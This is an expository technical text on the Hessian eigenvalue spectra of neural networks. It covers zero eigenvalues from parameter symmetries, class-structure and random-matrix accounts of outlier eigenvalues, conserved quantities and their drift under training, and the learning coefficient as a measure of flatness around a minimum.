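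**Width.** Widening a network adds zeros through exact symmetries, but far fewer than the measured spectra contain. In the MNIST networks, each additional hidden unit adds 795 parameters and two guaranteed zeros, one from rescaling and one from the softmax shift. The networks for two Gaussian clusters have the same mismatch at every size. With hidden layers of width h, they have h² + 6h + 2 parameters and, by Arjevani's count, at least 3h + 1 zeros at a stationary point.

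| Width h | Parameters | Guaranteed zeros | Share guaranteed | Share outside the two outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 7 | 39% | 89% |
| 6 | 74 | 19 | 26% | 97% |
| 10 | 162 | 31 | 19% | 99% |
| 14 | 282 | 43 | 15% | 99% |
| 18 | 434 | 55 | 13% | 99.5% |

As the network widens, the bulk makes up a larger share of the spectrum and the guaranteed zeros a smaller one. Spare or always-on units would produce this trend, as would the broken linear symmetries that Kühn and Rosenow propose, because the number of flat directions from each can grow as fast as the number of weights.

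The MNIST experiments can't separate the effects of these causes from the effect of having little data. With 1,000 images, the rank of G is at most 9,000. This bound doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues for 10 hidden units, but it guarantees at least 46,660 out of 55,660 for 70 units. Sagun and colleagues trained networks of both widths and found that the distribution of the large eigenvalues kept its shape. Many MNIST pixels are also black in every image, so the weights from those pixels to the hidden units never affect the output.

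**Activation.** Tanh and GELU units have no rescaling symmetry. Language models with such activations still have a bulk of near-zero eigenvalues, so the bulk does not require that symmetry.

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun repeated the two-cluster experiment with squared loss and again found isolated eigenvalues and a bulk at zero. Squared loss doesn't have the softmax shift symmetry, so that symmetry can't be the main source of the bulk.

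### Class structure and random matrices

Papyan explains the spectrum by the classes in the data rather than by symmetry. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) traces the outliers to the derivatives of the network's outputs, averaged over the examples of each class. The revised version of his 2018 study applies this analysis to all of G under cross-entropy loss.

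Each example has a gradient for each possible label, computed as if that label were correct. Grouping these gradients by true class and possible label gives C² groups for C classes. G is then a sum of three main parts. The first comes from the class averages and has rank at most C. The second comes from differences between group averages within a class and contributes about C² − 2C eigenvalues. The third comes from differences between examples within each group.

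Papyan tested this on VGG11 with 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Subtracting the class averages from G removed the outliers, and subtracting either of the other two parts removed one of two bulks. This is strong evidence that the outliers come from the class averages, because he constructed those averages without computing any eigenvectors.

We learn little about the zeros from this, though. With 1,360 images, G has at most 12,240 non-zero eigenvalues, so the three parts together describe less than 0.05% of the spectrum. The remaining eigenvalues are zero because there were so few images.

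Papyan also acknowledges in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) that the account predicts no separation into bulk and outliers when the classes outnumber the dimensions of a layer's features. In the model of Meterez and colleagues, 8,192 tokens serve as the classes and the features have 1,024 dimensions. The spectrum splits near rank 8,192, but the split separates thousands of eigenvalues from a gradually falling tail. Arjevani adds that regression has no classes, yet a ReLU network with a single output has a number of outliers that grows with the number of inputs.

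Random matrix theory treats the entries of the Hessian, or of the matrices that make it up, as random numbers. If a large symmetric matrix has independent random entries, its eigenvalues follow the Wigner law, a semicircular distribution centered at zero. This is a natural model for R, and it includes small eigenvalues but no build-up of exact zeros. If J is an n × d matrix of independent random numbers, the eigenvalues of JᵀJ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a natural model for G. This law includes a spike of exact zeros when d exceeds n, which again comes from the rank bound.

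*Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (2021), a review, shows only small deviations from the two laws in a random network with three layers of 20 units. For trained networks the agreement is poor. Papyan found that the density of R's eigenvalues for VGG11 on MNIST test images falls off as |λ| to a power between −2.2 and −2.7, depending on the estimation method, whereas a semicircle has a sharp edge. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) also reports a power law for trained networks.

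The outliers don't explain the mismatch. According to *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021), the bulk fits neither law even after outliers are added to the random matrix. The review reports a better fit from products of random matrices and from random matrices with many entries set to zero. These models can reproduce the shape of a bulk, but they are chosen to match the spectrum, so they don't explain why a particular direction in a particular network is flat. They also describe very large matrices, whereas a network with 18 parameters already has two outliers and a bulk near zero.

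## Evidence from moving along the flat directions

Measured spectra of large networks do not clearly resolve the eigenvalues nearest zero, and even an exact zero eigenvalue describes the loss only for an infinitesimal step. To find out how flat a direction is, researchers can track the parameters during training, deliberately move them a finite distance, or measure the size of the low-loss region around a minimum.

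### Conserved quantities

Gradient flow moves the parameters perpendicular to every generator. For the rescaling of a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u, the generator is (w, b, −u), so

w · dw/dt + b db/dt − u · du/dt = 0.

The left-hand side is half the rate of change of

Q = ‖w‖² + b² − ‖u‖².

Q therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, as a² − b² does in the two-weight network. Kunin and colleagues derive similar laws for other symmetries. The softmax shift conserves the sum of each column of the last weight matrix, and batch normalisation conserves the squared length of a unit's incoming weights and bias.

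A conserved quantity also gives a null direction. If Q never changes under gradient flow, then ∇Q · ∇L = 0 for every θ. Differentiating this gives H∇Q = 0 at a stationary point, by the same steps that gave Hφ' = 0. One can therefore check a null direction by tracking Q during training, without computing any part of the Hessian.

Not every symmetry has a corresponding conserved quantity. For two linear layers, every entry of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant, which gives h(h + 1)/2 conserved quantities. Zhao and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on flat minima that this is fewer than the h² dimensions of the orbit, because rotations of the hidden units contribute no conserved quantities. In the linear network with N = h = 20 and C = 3, symmetry guarantees 400 zeros but gives only 210 conserved quantities, and the other 190 directions are rotations.

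### How training breaks the conservation laws

Real training uses finite steps, random batches and usually weight decay. For plain stochastic gradient descent, one can work out exactly what a single step does to Q. Let g_in and g_out be the batch gradients for the unit's incoming parameters (weights and bias) and its outgoing weights. A step with learning rate η and weight decay μ multiplies the parameters by 1 − ημ and subtracts η times the gradient. When one expands the squares, the gradient identity cancels the cross terms, leaving

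Q_new = (1 − ημ)² Q + η² (‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²).

Weight decay shrinks Q, and finite steps push it up or down depending on which gradient is longer. Random batches do not change Q by themselves, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetry as the full loss, so its gradient is also perpendicular to the generator. Noise affects Q only by making the squared gradients larger.

Kunin and colleagues derived a continuous-time version of this formula and tested it on VGG-16, trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 256. They tracked the column sums of the final layer and, for the rescaling symmetry, the difference between the squared channel norms of the fourth and fifth convolutional layers. In a version with batch normalisation, they tracked the squared channel norms of the second convolutional layer. The predicted curves matched the measured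 ones almost perfectly.

The column sums are the simplest case, because their gradient terms cancel completely and each step multiplies the sum by 1 − ημ. With μ = 10⁻⁴, each step removes one part in 100,000 of the sum. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so 100 epochs take about 39,000 steps and leave 68% of the initial sum. For a rescaling, the weight decay term alone would take about 35,000 steps, or 89 epochs, to halve Q.

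The decay rates of a column sum, μ, and of Q, 2μ, equal the eigenvalues that weight decay gives to the softmax shift and the ReLU rescaling, respectively, at a stationary point. Tracking a column sum therefore measures an eigenvalue of 0.0001 in a network with millions of parameters, where a Lanczos estimate with bumps 0.003 wide would show only a peak at zero.

The test has limits. The formula for the column sum holds at every setting of the weights, so agreement mainly confirms that the network and the optimiser behave as the algebra assumes. For the squared norms, the predicted curves are not forecasts, because they use gradient lengths that Kunin and colleagues measured during training. The test also works only for conserved quantities that are already known. For VGG-16 with batch normalisation, Kunin and colleagues count 12,751 parameter combinations whose motion they can describe, which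 is less than 0.1% of the number of parameters. The method gives no information about the rest of the near-zero bulk.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, can turn the slow decay into an oscillation. With a weight decay of 0.005, the column sums decayed smoothly at momentum 0 and 0.9 but oscillated at 0.99.

The broken conservation law has a lasting effect on batch-normalised units. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the unit's weight vector, so it lengthens the vector, while weight decay shortens it. Kunin and colleagues find that when the two effects balance, the vector keeps turning at a constant speed. In their continuous-time model, this speed is √(2ημ) radians per step, or about a quarter of a degree for η = 0.1 and μ = 10⁻⁴. The gradient therefore never vanishes, as expected, because such a unit has no stationary point under weight decay.

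### Drift caused by noise and large steps

Yang and Ziyin give a formula for the effect of noise. They consider stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time model of training with noisy gradients, and a conserved quantity K whose gradient is the generator. For a ReLU rescaling, K = Q/2. It drifts at the rate

dK/dt = −(σ²/2) ∇K · ∇Tr Σ,

where σ sets the strength of the noise, Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients on individual examples, and its trace Tr Σ is the total variance. The drift follows from the Hessian identity applied to each example's loss, and it moves the parameters along the orbit towards points where the gradients are less noisy.

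The two-weight network shows where this leads. Suppose that each training target is 1 plus random noise with standard deviation s, and that training uses one example at a time. If the error on an example is r = ab − y, where y is its target, the gradient is (rb, ra), and without weight decay the step formula becomes

Q_new = (1 − η²r²) Q, with Q = a² − b².

Noise in the targets keeps r away from zero even when ab = 1, so Q shrinks towards zero and the weights drift towards a balanced point, a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, where the sharpness is lowest. With η = 0.1, Q halves about every 70 steps when s = 1 and about every 7,000 steps when s = 0.1. If the network fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes at the minimum and the drift stops.

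The same formula explains why large steps reduce Q without any noise. At the edge of stability, ab oscillates around its target, so r² stays positive. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis show that a minimum with target 1 is stable only if |Q| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1), a limit of 0.97 for η = 0.9. In their three runs, with learning rates between 0.90 and 0.96, Q fell to this limit and stayed there. In a product of two matrices with two hidden units, gradient descent broke all three conservation laws even though only one eigenvalue was at the stability limit. They found that Q can drift in either direction for ReLU units.

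The drift is minor when the learning rate η is small. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a loss that depends on two weight matrices only through their product, one step changes the total imbalance ‖W₂‖² − ‖W₁‖² by at most η² times the squared length of the gradient. A small step lowers the loss by about η times that squared length, so the total drift over a full-batch run is at most about η times the total drop in the loss.

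### Moving the parameters on purpose

If a symmetry is exact, moving the parameters any distance with the formula for φ leaves the loss unchanged, so doing this in a trained network tests little beyond the code. But it does reveal a problem with probing a null direction along a straight line.

At a = 2, b = ½ the generator is (2, −½). A straight step of size t leads to (2 + 2t, ½ − t/2), where the product is 1 − t² and the loss is ½t⁴. With t = 0.5 the loss is 0.031. Moving along the orbit to α = 0.5 gives about (3.30, 0.30), where the loss is still zero. The loss along the straight line grows as the fourth power of the step, as x² + y⁴ does along y, even though x² + y⁴ has no curve of constant loss through its minimum. Quartic growth along a straight line therefore rules out ordinary curvature but not a curved valley of constant loss. When there is no formula for the valley, following it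 requires taking short steps and recomputing the null directions after each one.

Zhao and colleagues also move parameters where no exact symmetry of the usual kind exists. They can multiply a layer's incoming weights by any invertible matrix, then adjust the outgoing weights to keep the output on one chosen input the same. For a single tanh unit f = a·tanh(wx) and the input x = 1, this replaces w by cw and a by a·tanh(w)/tanh(cw). If a = 1 and tanh(w) = ½, doubling w gives tanh(2w) = 0.8 and a = 0.625, so the output remains ½. For c near 1, (a, w) moves along (3, −2), the unit's null direction when it fits a single example.

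However, the output at x = 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.61. These transformations therefore follow directions that are flat because data are scarce, and that become curved as more examples are added. Zhao and colleagues guarantee a constant output for only one input at a time, because their construction needs linear independence to handle several inputs, and common activations can destroy it. In their experiments, small transformations of a trained network left the loss approximately unchanged. Averaging the transformed networks gave an ensemble that was more robust to some adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to cause errors.

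Moving along an exact orbit changes subsequent training. The two-weight network has the same loss at (1, 2) and (4, ½), but the gradient has length 2.2 at the first point and 4.0 at the second. Near a minimum of this network, gradient flow shrinks the error at a rate equal to the sharpness, √(Q² + 4), so unbalanced weights converge faster as long as the steps are small enough to be stable. Zhao and colleagues report that Q also affects the convergence rate and the Hessian's eigenvalues in larger networks. They also report that common initialisation schemes keep Q in a narrow range, so training reaches only a small part of each extended minimum.

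The Hessian also does not determine how far a valley extends. The curve ab = 1 has two branches, one with positive weights and one with negative weights. The eigenvalues at (2, ½) and (−2, −½) are identical, but no path of zero loss connects the two points. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in linear networks with invertible weight matrices, any two minima are connected up to a permutation of hidden units. The permutation can be necessary because no continuous path of invertible matrices joins one with positive determinant to one with negative determinant, and swapping two hidden units changes the sign of the determinant.

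### Slow motion along nearly flat directions

A slightly broken symmetry leaves a direction of low curvature in the loss, along which gradient descent converges slowly. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue, so halving the distance takes about 0.7/(ηλ) steps when ηλ is small.

In a toy experiment, Bamler and Mandt factorised a 10 × 10 matrix at each of 30 time steps, using three-dimensional vectors and a coupling of strength 10 between neighbouring steps. The data were the same at every step, so the best solution was too. After about 400 iterations, gradient descent had found a good factorisation for each step separately, but the vectors still twisted smoothly around the origin from one step to the next. Removing that twist took many more iterations because the curvature along it is so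 small.

The same pattern appeared in larger models. In one, which used 18 million film ratings divided into 100 periods, the symmetry-aware optimiser and a standard one differed little in total loss. But the coupling term, which measures the twist, converged at least ten times faster with the symmetry-aware optimiser.

The clearest evidence comes from word vectors that they trained on books from 1800 to 2008. With a standard optimiser, no word's vector for 1800 had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with its vector for 2008, and some similarities were negative. Searching the 1800 vectors for the words nearest to the modern "car" gave "shell", "roof" and "ceiling". With their optimiser, the list included "boat", "saddle" and "wagon". Yet the average log-likelihood on held-out text differed by only 0.0006 (−0.5323 against −0.5317).

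Parameters can move far enough along a nearly flat direction to become uninterpretable without visibly changing the loss. The Hessian's spectrum would show a small eigenvalue but not how far the parameters moved. Slow progress alone does not identify a broken symmetry, since any direction with small curvature also slows progress, including one that is flat only because an input hardly varies. Bamler and Mandt could attribute the slowness to symmetry because they knew the rotations in advance and could act on them separately.

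### The volume around a minimum

The learning coefficient measures flatness without following any particular direction. Near a minimum θ*, the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of L(θ*) shrinks like ε^κ, possibly times a power of log(1/ε), as ε falls. The exponent κ is the learning coefficient.

A direction with positive curvature λ allows steps up to √(2ε/λ), so it contributes ½ to the exponent. A flat direction allows steps of a fixed size and contributes nothing. If the minima near θ* form a smooth surface, with k zero eigenvalues along it and positive curvature across it, then

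κ = (d − k)/2.

For the loss x⁴, the condition x⁴ < ε allows steps up to ε^¼, so κ = ¼. The Hessian at the minimum is zero, so d = k = 1 and the formula gives 0, which is too small because the null direction is not flat.

It can never be smaller. Near a minimum of a smooth loss, one can choose coordinates that split the loss into squares, one for each positive eigenvalue, and a remainder that depends on k other coordinates. The remainder grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, so these k coordinates together add between 0 and k/4 to κ. It follows that

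d − 2κ ≤ k ≤ 2(d − 2κ).

The learning coefficient therefore determines the number of zero eigenvalues to within a factor of two, and if κ exceeds (d − k)/2, some null directions are not completely flat. The small examples, which one can work out by hand, include both cases.

| Loss and minimum | d | k | (d − k)/2 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, target 1, any minimum | 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Two weights, target 0, at a = b = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | ½ |
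| x² + y⁴ at the origin | 2 | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| Two identical tanh units, a₁ = a₂ = 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1¼ |
| Linear network 20–20–3, exact fit, full rank | 460 | 400 | 30 | 30 |

With target 0, the minima of the two-weight network form two crossing lines. At the crossing, moving either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but moving both raises it, so the two directions are flat but the plane they span is not. For the identical tanh units, the extra ¼ comes from moving the incoming weights apart, which raises the loss only as the fourth power of the distance moved. In the 20–20–3 network there is no excess, so all 400 null directions are flat.

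Unlike the sharpness, the coefficient is constant along an orbit, because a smooth invertible change of parameters scales volumes near any point by only a bounded factor.

In larger networks, one can estimate κ by sampling. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps around the minimum and, at temperature T, visits each parameter setting with probability proportional to exp(−L/T). The average excess loss divided by T approaches κ as T falls. An ordinary curved direction contributes ½ to this ratio, a quartic one ¼ and a flat one 0. Adding a penalty (c/2)‖θ − θ*‖² keeps the sampler from drifting away along flat directions.

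This penalty limits what the estimate can resolve, because a direction with eigenvalue λ now contributes ½λ/(λ + c) instead of ½. With c = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.0002, which weight decay of 10⁻⁴ gives a ReLU rescaling, contributes 0.01 and looks almost exactly flat. Lowering c helps only if the sampler runs long enough to explore the wider region, and a poorly explored region gives a wrong estimate with no warning. The estimate is also a single number for the whole neighbourhood, to which orbit directions and transverse flat directions both contribute zero. It can therefore show how much of the kernel is flat, but not how much of the flatness comes from symmetry.
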